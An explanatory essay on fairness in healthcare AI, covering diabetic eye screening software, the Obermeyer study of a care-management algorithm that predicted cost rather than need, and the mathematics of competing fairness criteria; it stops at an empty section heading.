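# Fairness in healthcare AI and structural injustice: what technical fixes can and cannot do

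## How a clinical algorithm is built, and how health inequality reaches it

A clinical algorithm is a rule or trained model that turns patient data into a score, grade or recommendation for care. It can be as simple as a rule that breast screening starts at 40, as Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models*. Other examples are SCORE2, an equation that European doctors use to estimate a person's ten-year risk of heart disease, and the AI systems that read medical scans. Researchers who work on fairness in healthcare AI study whether such tools serve some groups of patients worse than others, and what to do about it. They include computer scientists, doctors, philosophers and lawyers, and they disagree about where the unfairness lies.

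Screening for diabetic eye disease is a useful example because researchers have documented nearly every step. In diabetic retinopathy, high blood sugar damages the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The disease causes no symptoms early on and can cause blindness, but treatment works if it comes in time. The UK therefore invites everyone aged 12 or over with diabetes to have their eyes photographed every one or two years. According to the UK National Screening Committee's *UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence in the diabetic eye screening programme* (2026), a trained grader looks at each set of pictures, a second grader checks those that show damage or are hard to read, and a third settles any disagreement.

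### From a problem to a labelled photograph

Building a clinical algorithm starts with deciding that a task is worth automating. In England's diabetic eye screening programme, the reason was workload. Graders there work through more than 12 million retinal images a year, according to *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025). In 2024 the screening committee received a proposal to replace the first grader with software. The committee's evidence review, *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026), explains that humans would see only the images that the software flagged or could not read, plus a random tenth of the rest. The proposers hoped to cut grading sessions and costs, which is a sensible aim but does not address the people who never attend screening.

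Funding and data also affect which problems developers choose to work on. *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society* (Lin and Chen, 2022) compares two inherited diseases of similar severity in the United States. Cystic fibrosis, which mostly affects White people, gets 3.4 times as much research funding per patient as sickle cell anaemia, which mostly affects Black people. Developers also need large digital datasets, which are far more common in rich countries.

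The next step is data collection. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning*, a 2017 paper by Krause, Gulshan and colleagues at Google Research, describes a model trained on more than 1.6 million photographs of 238,610 people. Apart from one public dataset, the photographs were of patients who had gone for screening at three Indian eye hospitals and at clinics in the EyePACS network.

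A piece of patient data that a model takes as input is a feature. In many clinical algorithms the features are things like age, blood pressure or postcode; here they are pixels. The earliest sign of retinopathy is a tiny bulge in a blood vessel, a microaneurysm, and in the 299-pixel-wide images of an earlier Google model it could occupy a single pixel or less. Krause and colleagues raised the width to 779 pixels, which gave the same bulge nearly seven. (Most of the benefit had arrived by about 450.)

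Developers also need a label, the recorded outcome they train the model to predict. For retinopathy, the label is a severity grade, from none to proliferative, the stage at which fragile new vessels grow. People assign these grades, and they can disagree considerably. Krause and colleagues had three retina specialists grade 1,958 photographs separately, then discuss the disputed ones until they agreed. Each specialist working alone had caught only 74% to 82% of the cases that the final consensus graded as moderate or worse disease. A majority vote among the three caught 88%, and the specialists identified the rest only through discussion.

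Other teams choose the reference grade differently. In a study of Thailand's national programme, *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2018), two specialists took turns revising their grades, each seeing the other's grade and comments. If they still disagreed after three rounds, a senior colleague decided alone. English researchers usually use the final grade that the screening programme recorded. Rudnicka and colleagues admit that this grade is not an absolute truth, because only a tenth of the images that the first grader judges free of disease are graded again.

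Sometimes the data don't contain what developers want to predict, so they choose a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Properly diagnosing swelling at the centre of the retina generally requires a stereoscopic picture or a depth scan. Krause and colleagues had only flat photographs, so they used fatty deposits called hard exudates as a proxy, and listed this among the study's limitations. The choice of proxy was much more consequential in a US algorithm that predicted patients' costs in place of their needs.

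"Proxy" can also mean a feature that correlates with membership of a group, whether or not anyone intended it to, and the two meanings are often confused. Lin and Chen give the example of the American ZIP code, which often tracks race. A designer can replace a poor stand-in for need with a better one, but deleting the race column doesn't remove the link between address and race, because that link comes from where people live.

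### Training, thresholds and base rates

During training, the software repeatedly takes in a photograph whose grade is known, produces a confidence score for each possible grade, and slightly adjusts millions of internal numbers to bring its next scores closer to the correct grade. The finished model turns a new photograph into a number between 0 and 1.

To turn a score into a decision, someone must set a threshold above which the clinic flags, refers or treats a patient. A lower threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms. Rudnicka and colleagues' results show this trade-off across eight commercial systems, which they ran on about 1.2 million images from the screening programme in North East London. The system from NEC Software Solutions caught 98.7% of the cases that needed referral, the best result of the eight, but it also flagged 69.5% of the visits that did not need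 one, the worst result. A system called MONA flagged only 13.5% of those visits but caught fewer of the real cases, 84.2%. The right threshold depends on how bad a missed case is, how bad a false alarm is, and who bears the consequences of each.

The chance that a flagged patient has the condition also depends on the base rate, which is the share of the group that has it. In the London data the base rate was about 12% (24,479 referable cases in 201,438 visits), so about 120 of every 1,000 visits would involve referable disease. By MONA's figures, the software would flag 101 of those and 119 of the other 880, and a little under half of its flags would be right. If only 6% of a group had the disease, the same software would flag about 51 people correctly and 127 wrongly per 1,000, so fewer than three in ten flags would be right. Much of the disagreement over fairness formulas comes from this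 effect of the base rate.

### In the clinic

Scotland and Portugal already use software for first grading. The UK National Screening Committee did not recommend it for UK programmes as of May 2026, when it opened a consultation on an evidence review. The review judged some systems good enough to test in the NHS. It had ample evidence on accuracy, but only a handful of studies, from Spain and the United States, on the effects on patients, staff and workload. It found no relevant British study of value for money.

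Data from clinics are messier than test sets. A scoping review, *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Clinical Practice*, reports that between 3% and 24% of images were too poor to grade, with cataracts and small pupils among the causes. It also describes an Australian study in which software trained on photographs from a Chinese population raised more false alarms for Aboriginal patients than for other Australians.

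A grade helps a patient only if somebody acts on it. *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, 2026) describes a trial of 2,378 people at 24 Tanzanian hospitals. When AI supported the screening, 35.9% of the patients with referable disease reached a specialist within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% under standard screening. According to the Chinese news report *AI辅助筛查有助于糖尿病患者及时接受眼科诊疗* (焦作网, 2026), the researchers attribute the difference to faster results, and not much to accuracy. The software gave a result on the spot, so staff could advise patients face to face, while patients in the other group often waited weeks for a phone call. Despite this large gain, nearly two thirds of the patients in the AI group who needed a specialist had not seen one after eight weeks, and the researchers say that access to specialists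 has to improve as well.

### How unequal lives become data

Transport, income, housing, schooling and the distance to a clinic all shape health. Public health researchers call these conditions of places and institutions social determinants, and health differs widely with them. In England, male life expectancy at birth in 2022 to 2024 was 73.2 years in the most deprived tenth of areas and 83.6 in the least deprived tenth, according to the Office for National Statistics in *Healthy life expectancy by national area deprivation, England and Wales* (2026). The gap in years of good health was wider, at 49.8 against 69.2 for males and 48.2 against 68.5 for females. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) reports a life expectancy of 71.1 years for American Indians and Alaska Natives, 74.8 for Black Americans, 78.9 for White Americans and 85.8 for Asian Americans.

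Health inequality can enter a model even if no programmer is prejudiced. If a woman with diabetes misses an appointment because she cannot get the afternoon off work, no photograph is taken. She is then missing from the training data, and the developers cannot tell. Lin and Chen describe the result across the US, where electronic health records come largely from White patients with private insurance and include far fewer uninsured Black and Hispanic patients.

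Late diagnosis is a worse problem because it makes records wrong. If the label is "has a diagnosis on file", a sick person whom no doctor has examined counts as healthy. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) treat this underdiagnosis as a form of label bias. Symptom scores can fail in a similar way. Chakradeo and colleagues describe the scores doctors use to track bowel disease in children. Families with low health literacy tend to report fewer symptoms, which lowers the child's score and may delay treatment.

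Poor records make all this hard to detect. Fewer than 20% of public retinal image datasets include patient characteristics such as age, sex or ethnicity, according to *Machine learning derived retinal pigment score from ophthalmic imaging shows ethnicity is not biology*. Researchers can't use the rest to compare a model's performance between groups. Even the American life expectancy figures above are adjusted because death certificates sometimes give the wrong race.

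To find which of these problems does the most damage, Ceccon and colleagues deliberately corrupted the training data in seven datasets and tested the resulting models on untouched data. They removed some or all members of the disadvantaged group, and also flipped some of that group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones. Missing people mattered less than most of the literature assumes, and far less than wrong labels combined with features that reveal group membership. The corruption was artificial and only two of the datasets were medical, so the result may not hold everywhere. If it does, recruiting more patients from a neglected group will help less than hoped whenever their records contain the same missed diagnoses. Models that learn from billing records are exposed to this problem, but those that learn from eye photographs are fairly well protected, because a specialist grades the damage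 visible in the picture, whatever the patient's history with doctors.

The errors can also reinforce themselves. A patient with a falsely low score gets less care and so has fewer recorded diagnoses, and developers then train the next version of the algorithm on those records.

### Differences, unfair differences and technical fixes

We can find a difference between two groups by counting, but calling it unfair also makes a claim about why it exists and whether people could have arranged things differently. Macular degeneration, another eye disease, is more common in people of European ancestry than in people of Asian or African ancestry, which is not in itself unfair. The ten-year gap between rich and poor districts in England does seem unfair, because it follows conditions that governments can change and that children do not choose to be born into.

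Differences in software error rates need the same care. Among London patients without referable disease, the EyeArt system flagged 48% of Black patients' visits and 36% of White patients', while DRISTi flagged 38% of Black patients' visits and 54% of White patients'. Under the English proposal, a false alarm only means that a human looks at the picture, so the patient may lose very little. The same percentages would be much harder to defend if a flag meant a day's unpaid travel to a hospital. Treating everyone the same can also be unfair. Danish doctors judge the growth of every fetus against Scandinavian data, and Chakradeo and colleagues warn that this can misclassify healthy babies of Southeast Asian descent as abnormally small.

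Many proposed remedies are purely technical fixes: changes to the data, model or threshold that leave the tool's purpose and the institution around it as they were. For example, Rudnicka and colleagues counted every patient with poor eyesight as a positive result, which raised the weakest system's detection rate from about 84% to 87%. Evening clinics, bus fares and more eye surgeons are not technical fixes. Some projects are only partly technical. In *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system for diabetic retinal disease*, researchers report adapting an authorised system to a cheaper handheld camera, in the hope that more clinics would adopt it. The adaptation is technical, but whether a poor clinic buys the camera depends on its budget.

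For the more serious grades of retinopathy, the eight London systems showed no systematic bias by ethnicity, sex or deprivation. Equal performance across these groups is therefore achievable, at least on this task. But it does not determine who attends screening or who gets treated afterwards, and it leaves open whether an algorithm can be fair when the conditions that produced its data are unfair.

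There are four main views of algorithmic fairness. The statistical view is that an algorithm is fair when its error rates, or other measures of performance, are equal across groups. Others, including the philosopher Brian Hedden, prioritize sound prediction. They hold that a model can be fair even when these measures differ, and that the injustice may lie in society or in how people use the predictions. A third view focuses on designers, whose choices of problem, label and data introduce unfairness and could prevent much of it. The structural view, which draws on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, is that the injustice lies in how laws, habits, resources and the algorithm itself combine to limit some people's lives.

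## The care-management algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

People on all four sides of this argument cite the same case. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial product that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help. Ziad Obermeyer, an emergency doctor and researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and his co-authors had the algorithm's inputs, its predictions and the patients' later outcomes, a combination outsiders rarely get to see. With this data, they could show both that the algorithm was biased and how the bias arose.

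### The programme and the score

The extra help, known as high-risk care management, gives patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses, more primary care appointments and better coordinated treatment. It is expensive, so hospitals have to choose who gets it. Ideally they would pick the patients who would benefit most, but that would require knowing how each patient would fare with and without the programme. Instead, they assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and try to predict who those patients are. By industry estimates, health systems apply such prediction tools to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

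The data came from a large academic hospital and covered 2013 to 2015. They included 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White and gave no other race or ethnicity. All were insured. The algorithm scored each patient each year, and the hospital automatically identified anyone above the 97th percentile for the programme. For patients above the 55th percentile, the hospital sent their primary care doctor background information and asked the doctor to consider enrolling them.

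The features came from the previous year's insurance claims: age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs. The developers had deliberately left out race. The label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year.

Cost is a tempting label. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer calls it an efficient summary of a person's health needs, available in many datasets and usable without cleaning. Predicting cost also suits one of the programmes' aims, saving money, and it was standard practice among manufacturers. When the Society of Actuaries, a professional body for insurance risk specialists, compared the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost, so a hospital that consulted the comparison would have learned very little about whether the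 algorithms found the sickest patients.

### Equal costs, unequal illness

Obermeyer and colleagues first compared the scores with the number of active chronic conditions each patient had. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Diagnosis counts miss undiagnosed disease, so the researchers also looked at blood tests and blood pressure. Among patients with the same score, Black patients had systolic blood pressure 5.7 mmHg higher than White patients, and their HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Based on earlier clinical research, differences this large imply mortality differences of 7.6% and 30% respectively.

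The researchers then compared the scores with cost and found little difference between Black and White patients with similar scores. At the median score, Black patients' later costs averaged $5,147 and White patients' $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. A score is calibrated across groups if patients with the same score have the same average outcome regardless of group. This score was roughly calibrated for cost but badly miscalibrated for health.

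Both results hold because hospitals and insurers spend different amounts on equally ill people. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients, or $1,144 less when the particular illnesses are also held constant. The raw averages don't show this gap because Black patients were considerably sicker, with an average of 1.90 active conditions against 1.20, and so cost more overall ($8,442 against $7,540).

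Suppose, using invented figures, that each chronic condition adds $3,000 to a White patient's yearly costs, and that a Black patient with the same number of conditions costs $1,800 less. With four conditions each, the White patient costs $12,000 and the Black patient $10,200. A model that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the White patient higher, although the two are equally ill. The Black patient would need 4.6 conditions to reach $12,000.

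Let *h* be a patient's number of conditions, *a* the cost of each one and *d* the shortfall in spending on each Black patient. Spending is *ah* for a White patient and *ah − d* for a Black patient. If the score *R* predicts cost perfectly, White patients with that score have *R/a* conditions and Black patients have *(R + d)/a*. The difference is *d/a* at every score, or 0.6 conditions in the example.

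This example contains no prediction error, so more data or a more powerful model would not help. As Obermeyer and colleagues put it, accurate prediction of costs "necessarily means being racially biased on health". Leaving out race doesn't help much either, because the features include last year's costs, which already reflect the lower spending. Including race could make things worse. Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms*, on the formulas behind payments in the US public insurance programme for older people, cites earlier findings that adding indicators of marginalised groups can reinforce the spending inequities already in the data.

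Obermeyer and colleagues draw on earlier research for two broad explanations of why Black patients cost less, even though everyone in the study was insured. Black patients are more likely to be poor, and poor patients have more trouble with transport, time off work and childcare. Race also affects care more directly, through discrimination, mistrust and poor communication. In one trial, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up noticeably more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor. The hospital's data were not enough to separate these causes. They did show that Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, as would be expected if many of them were getting care late.

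### What a different label would do

Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation to measure how many patients the bias affected. They compared a White patient above the threshold with a Black patient below it, and swapped the two if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients on either side of the threshold were equally sick. At the 97th percentile, the Black share of patients automatically identified for the programme rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

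The 46.5% figure is better understood as a measure of how large the gap in health was than as the share that a repaired algorithm would select. The simulation uses the number of conditions that patients turned out to have, which nobody knows for certain in advance, and it can only replace White patients with Black patients.

A second experiment gives a more realistic idea of what a repair could achieve. The researchers trained three models on the hospital's data, all without race and differing only in the label. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost, meaning the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and the last predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers tested all three on the third of the data they had held back. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

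| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Replacing the cost label with the health label nearly doubles the Black share of the top group, from 14.1% in the researchers' own cost model. (The commercial product's figure was 17.7%.) The health model's top group accounts for less of the hospital's total spending. But a care-management programme saves money mainly by preventing emergencies, and the health model identifies patients with high avoidable costs almost as well as the total-cost model does. The model trained on avoidable costs identifies them better than both, and selects many more Black patients than the total-cost model.

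In *Untangling AI Bias with Dr. Ziad Obermeyer*, an interview for her health podcast, Williams (2024) raised the cynical possibility that health plans had only ever cared about cost. Obermeyer replied that even an insurer interested purely in profit should not use total cost as the label, because it picks out people who already get plenty of care. Such an insurer should look for people who cost little now but will cost a great deal later, when their untreated diabetes or heart failure gets worse. His own table supports him on avoidable costs, though it doesn't show that the health label would save more money than the original one.

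### The 2026 re-audit

Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) re-examined the case in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, using 48,784 synthetic records that the original team had generated from the real ones and made public. They sorted the records into "pockets" of patients with similar medical histories, without using race or sex, and compared the predicted number of chronic conditions with the actual number in each pocket. They tested the commercial score, after converting it from a cost score into a prediction of illness, and two simple models that differed only in the outcome they were trained to predict.

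The converted commercial score was accurate on average, predicting 1.35 conditions per patient when the actual figure was 1.36. But it predicted 0.78 too few for patients with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, who made up a third of the records, and too many for everyone healthier. For the 3% of records with the most earlier conditions and kidney disease, it predicted 4.3 conditions when there were 7.7.

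The score underestimated very sick patients of both races, so a better label would help sick White patients too, which is easy to miss in an analysis that only compares races. The score disadvantaged Black patients more for two reasons. First, they were more often very sick, with 49% of their records in the high blood pressure group, compared with 33% of White patients' records. Second, even within that group, the score underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.61 more than White patients'.

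Across all the records, the commercial score underestimated Black patients' number of conditions by 0.65 more than White patients'. Switching from a cost label to a health label in the simple models narrowed the racial gap by 0.47 conditions, to 0.13. The re-audit also found a gap between men and women, which the original study had not examined. The model with the cost label overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 relative to men's, so a hospital using it would have ranked some men too low. This gap was small in the commercial score and undetectable in the model with the health label. All these results come from synthetic patients, so the exact sizes may differ in the real population, but the effect of changing the label is consistent with the original experiment.

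### Label-choice bias

This problem is called label-choice bias, which is unfairness that arises because the label differs from what the decision is really about, and differs more for one group. Brookings' *To stop algorithmic bias, we first have to define it*, which Obermeyer co-wrote, calls what the algorithm should predict its "ideal target" and what it does predict its "actual target". In the hospital's case, the ideal target was the need for care and the actual target was the cost of care.

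The article proposes a two-step test. For each group, an auditor compares the scores first with the algorithm's actual target and then with its ideal target. The care-management algorithm passes the first step, where the target is cost, and fails the second, where the target is need. The auditor needs only the scores and some data on outcomes, so the company can keep its code secret. The article reports that the team has since found bias in a wide range of other algorithms and that biased proxies caused nearly all of it, but it gives no figures.

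Data on the ideal target, need, is hard to get. If a hospital had a perfect record of it, the developers could have used that as the label. The number of chronic conditions is a better proxy than cost but still imperfect, because it gives mild arthritis the same weight as advanced heart failure. Developers therefore have to justify whichever label they choose. Researchers call this step problem formulation and have developed a theory of design choices in data science around it.

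### Doctors changed little

The hospital's doctors also had a say in enrolment, so they had a chance to correct the algorithm's scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the figure would have been 18.3% if staff had picked at random among patients with similar scores. The doctors' correction was therefore less than one percentage point, a difference that chance could easily have produced.

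Staff could have enrolled a much larger share of Black patients using the same scores. If they had picked the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions from each band of scores, 26.9% of those enrolled would have been Black. If they had ignored the cost score and enrolled the patients with the worst predicted health, the figure would have been 29.2%. That group would have accounted for 7.6% of all active chronic conditions in the sample, compared with 3.3% for the patients who actually enrolled.

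The comparison is a slightly rough measure of doctors' judgment, because administrative rules also affected who could join. For example, patients in nursing homes were not eligible, and eligibility also depended on the patient's clinic. The data also come from a single hospital. Still, the comparison gives little support to the common assurance that an algorithm's bias matters less because a doctor makes the final decision.

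### The manufacturer's response

After finishing their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated it on its own national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. The manufacturer found the same bias, counting 48,772 more active chronic conditions among Black patients than among White patients with the same scores.

The two teams then tried to fix the algorithm by replacing the cost label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost, keeping the same features, patients and training method. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. This is an impressive result for such a small change, especially as cost remained part of the label. But it was measured on a prototype's scores, and no patient had yet received different care because of it.

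New York's financial and health regulators named the product, which the study had not identified, in a letter of 25 October 2019 to UnitedHealth Group, the largest American health insurer. Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm* identifies it as Impact Pro, which UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum sells to hospitals. The regulators told the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. UnitedHealth replied that the study had confirmed its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do."

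This is true, and it is the first half of the study's finding. The company also argued, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, that hospitals should treat the score as one of many pieces of information, the most important being the doctor's knowledge of the patient. Cynthia Burghard, an industry analyst, similarly asked whether the fault lay in the tool or in how the hospital had used it. The question is fair, since the 97th-percentile rule was the hospital's. But the doctors there did have other information, and the patients they enrolled had almost the same racial mix as the scores alone would have produced.

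Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker also reacted quickly. They wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, to the agency that runs Medicare, and to five of the largest health care companies, according to *Wyden, Booker Demand Answers on Biased Health Care Algorithms*, from Wyden's office. In December 2019, Nextgov's *Senators Want to Know How FTC, CMS Will Prevent Bias in Health Care Algorithms* reported that the manufacturer was working to fix its product.

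Obermeyer later told Williams that the company's technical staff had welcomed news of the problem and worked hard on the new version, but that the company's response "took a turn for the worse" once lawyers and risk managers became involved. He blames the fear of lawsuits, which he thinks discourages companies from admitting mistakes that nobody in the field had noticed.

In his written testimony to the US Senate, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) stated that many of the biased algorithms his team had studied were still in use, and that many developers were still selling predictions of cost as predictions of "health risks" or "health needs". He did not give a count. He knows the market well, but he also has an interest in it as a co-founder of Dandelion Health, which tests algorithms.

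He proposed that Medicare and other public programmes use their power as buyers. They would pay for an algorithm only if its developer stated plainly what it predicts and the algorithm predicted this accurately in independent data, overall and for each protected group. Drug regulation already works similarly, since a manufacturer has to declare which outcome a drug should improve before a trial can show whether it does.

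In January 2026 the NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, called for equity audits and a community veto over healthcare AI, according to DHInsights' *NAACP releases blueprint to tackle bias in healthcare AI* (2026). In June, on the KFF podcast episode *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026), Obermeyer discussed how far the industry had come since his study. But the evidence that a new label works is much better than the evidence that hospitals and insurers have adopted one.

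### What a new label leaves unchanged

Whether the repair counts as a purely technical fix depends on what the algorithm was for. If its purpose was to find patients in need, the new label simply made it better at finding them. If UnitedHealth is right that its purpose was to predict cost, the new label changes that purpose, even though the code would be identical, and somebody has to decide that need matters more.

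The health label is also based on medical records, which leave out missed diagnoses. If doctors miss more of Black patients' diseases, the model will still rank those patients too low, and 26.7% is lower than the share they should have. Modenesi and colleagues acknowledge that their audit cannot detect this error, because it uses the same recorded conditions as its ground truth.

How sick patients are also differs from how much they can benefit from the programme. A nurse and a few extra appointments may not help some of the sickest patients, but might prevent a heart attack in someone with fewer conditions. Training the algorithm to predict health instead of cost brings the hospital closer to choosing patients by need, but trials of the programmes are needed to show whether enrolment makes people healthier.

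Finally, relabelling the algorithm does not create more places in the care-management program. The hospital can still automatically identify only the top 3% of patients, and the new label moves some places from healthier patients to sicker ones. Those sicker patients benefit, and they may receive more primary care and help at home, so spending on them may even rise.

For everyone else, the $1,801 gap remains. In the formula above, the difference in illness between Black and White patients with the same score was *d/a*, where *d* is the shortfall in spending. A hospital can remove that difference by no longer ranking patients by cost, which takes a new label and some computing time. The difference would also disappear if *d* fell to zero, because cost would then be an equally good guide to illness for both groups. But that would require Black patients, including the large majority who never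 come near the programme's threshold, to get the same care as equally sick White patients.

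## The view that fairness means equal statistics between groups

People who hold the statistical view would judge fairness by comparing groups, the same method that exposed the care-management algorithm's bias. One attraction is that nobody has to prove bad intent. A well-meaning developer may look only at the overall detection rate and miss a large gap between groups. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, illustrate this with Lunit Insight CXR, a commercial program that reads chest X-rays. In the studies they collected, it caught 84% of cases on average, and women made up 47% of the patients. Suppose men and women were equally likely to be ill, and every missed case was a woman. Then 47 of every 100 cases would be women, and the program would miss 16 of them, catching only 66%. For Asian patients, who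 make up about 14% of a typical dataset, the detection rate could be zero by the same arithmetic. The software is very unlikely to be that bad, but ruling it out requires a count by group.

Outsiders can also calculate these statistics. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls its tests "oblivious" because they use only each person's prediction, true outcome and group. With two groups and yes-or-no predictions and outcomes, an auditor needs only eight counts.

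Finally, a number can go into a rule or a contract. Under the American "80% rule", one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of another's. Chakradeo and colleagues point out that TRIPOD+AI, a guideline for research papers on clinical prediction models, makes reporting on fairness mandatory. A hospital could also write a maximum gap in detection rates into a purchase agreement. This would be much easier to enforce than a promise to "promote equity", because a court could work out whether the seller had kept to it.

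### What the criteria measure

Let *Y* be 1 if a patient is ill and 0 if not, *F* be 1 if the model flags the patient, *R* be the patient's score, and *G* be the patient's group, a or b. Then P(*F* = 1 | *G* = a) is the share of group a that the model flags.

Demographic parity means that the model flags the same share of each group:

P(*F* = 1 | *G* = a) = P(*F* = 1 | *G* = b)

This suits hiring or university admissions better than medicine. If a disease is twice as common in one group, a perfect test will flag twice as many people there and so violate demographic parity. A careless test could satisfy it by flagging the sick in one group and an equal number of random people in the other. Hardt and colleagues raise both objections, and propose equalised odds instead:

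P(*F* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *G* = a) = P(*F* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *G* = b), for *y* = 1 and *y* = 0

When *y* is 1, each side is a group's true-positive rate (sensitivity), the share of its ill people whom the model flags. When *y* is 0, each side is a group's false-positive rate, the share of its healthy people whom the model flags. A perfect test satisfies equalised odds. Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker version, equal opportunity, which requires only equal true-positive rates.

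Calibration across groups works in the opposite direction, from the score to the illness:

P(*Y* = 1 | *R* = *r*, *G* = a) = P(*Y* = 1 | *R* = *r*, *G* = b), for every score *r*

If a score of 0.3 means a 30% risk for White patients, it should mean the same for Black patients. Chakradeo and colleagues report that the Framingham Offspring Risk Score for diabetes fails this test because it overestimated risk for White Americans and underestimated it for Black Americans. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* reports that a newer model passes, because the number of heart problems it predicted for each group (Black, White, male and female) matched the number that occurred.

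For yes-or-no flags, the counterpart of calibration is predictive parity, which means that flags are right equally often in each group:

P(*Y* = 1 | *F* = 1, *G* = a) = P(*Y* = 1 | *F* = 1, *G* = b)

Predictive parity requires the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who are really ill, to be equal across groups. A score can be calibrated, so that a given score corresponds to the same risk of illness in both groups, and still fail predictive parity. If one group's flagged patients mostly score just above the threshold and the other's score far above it, a larger share of the first group's flags will be wrong.

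Equalised odds protects a woman with undetected heart disease, who needs the model to detect it as reliably as it would in a man. Calibration protects her doctor, who sees only the score and needs it to indicate the same risk for a woman as for a man. Both demands seem reasonable, and it is natural to want a model that meets both.

### Why they cannot all hold

The best-known dispute over these criteria concerned COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was right about equally often for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both claims were correct. In the data,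 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended, and when base rates differ that much, a tool with predictive parity must have unequal error rates.

The proof takes only a few lines. Take a group of *N* people and let

- *p* be the base rate;
- TPR be the true-positive rate;
- FPR be the false-positive rate;
- PPV be the positive predictive value.

The group has *Np* ill people, so the model correctly flags *Np* × TPR of them. It has *N*(1 − *p*) healthy people, so the model wrongly flags *N*(1 − *p*) × FPR. By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Therefore

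*N*(1 − *p*) × FPR = *Np* × TPR × (1 − PPV)/PPV

and dividing both sides by *N*(1 − *p*) gives

FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and TPR, the last two factors are identical. The first factor depends only on the base rate, so if the base rates differ, the false-positive rates must differ too, unless the model produces no false positives or no true positives.

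Suppose a model screens two groups of 1,000 people, with a sensitivity of 80% and a positive predictive value of 50% in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 200 | 100 |
| Healthy | 800 | 900 |
| Ill and flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Healthy and flagged | 160 | 80 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 8.9% |

A healthy person in group A is more than twice as likely to get a false alarm as a healthy person in group B, even though the model finds the same share of sick people in each group and its flags are equally reliable. The example involves no prejudice or bad data. The hospital could raise group B's false-positive rate to 20% by flagging another 100 healthy people there, but this would help nobody and would lower the positive predictive value for group B to 31%.

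*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores, so it doesn't depend on choosing a threshold. It considers three conditions. The first is that the score is calibrated within each group, so that 30% of the people in each group who score 0.3 are ill. The second is that ill people have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that healthy people do too.

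Let *x* be the average score of healthy people and *y* the average score of ill people. If the score is calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of ill people in it, so the average score equals the base rate:

(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, and therefore *x* = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × (1 − *y*)

Because the factor *p*/(1 − *p*) appears again, if ill people's scores average 0.6 in both groups of the example, healthy people's scores must average 0.10 in group A and about 0.04 in group B. The averages for healthy people can match only if the base rates are equal or the model predicts perfectly, with *y* equal to 1 and *x* equal to 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect.

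The theorem applies however the scores are produced, whether by a neural network, a simple equation or a doctor's estimates. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a test for carriers of a disease that is more common among women than men. Any such test must either misstate the risk for one sex or give one sex higher average scores than the other, among either healthy people or carriers.

### What the theorem does and doesn't show about justice

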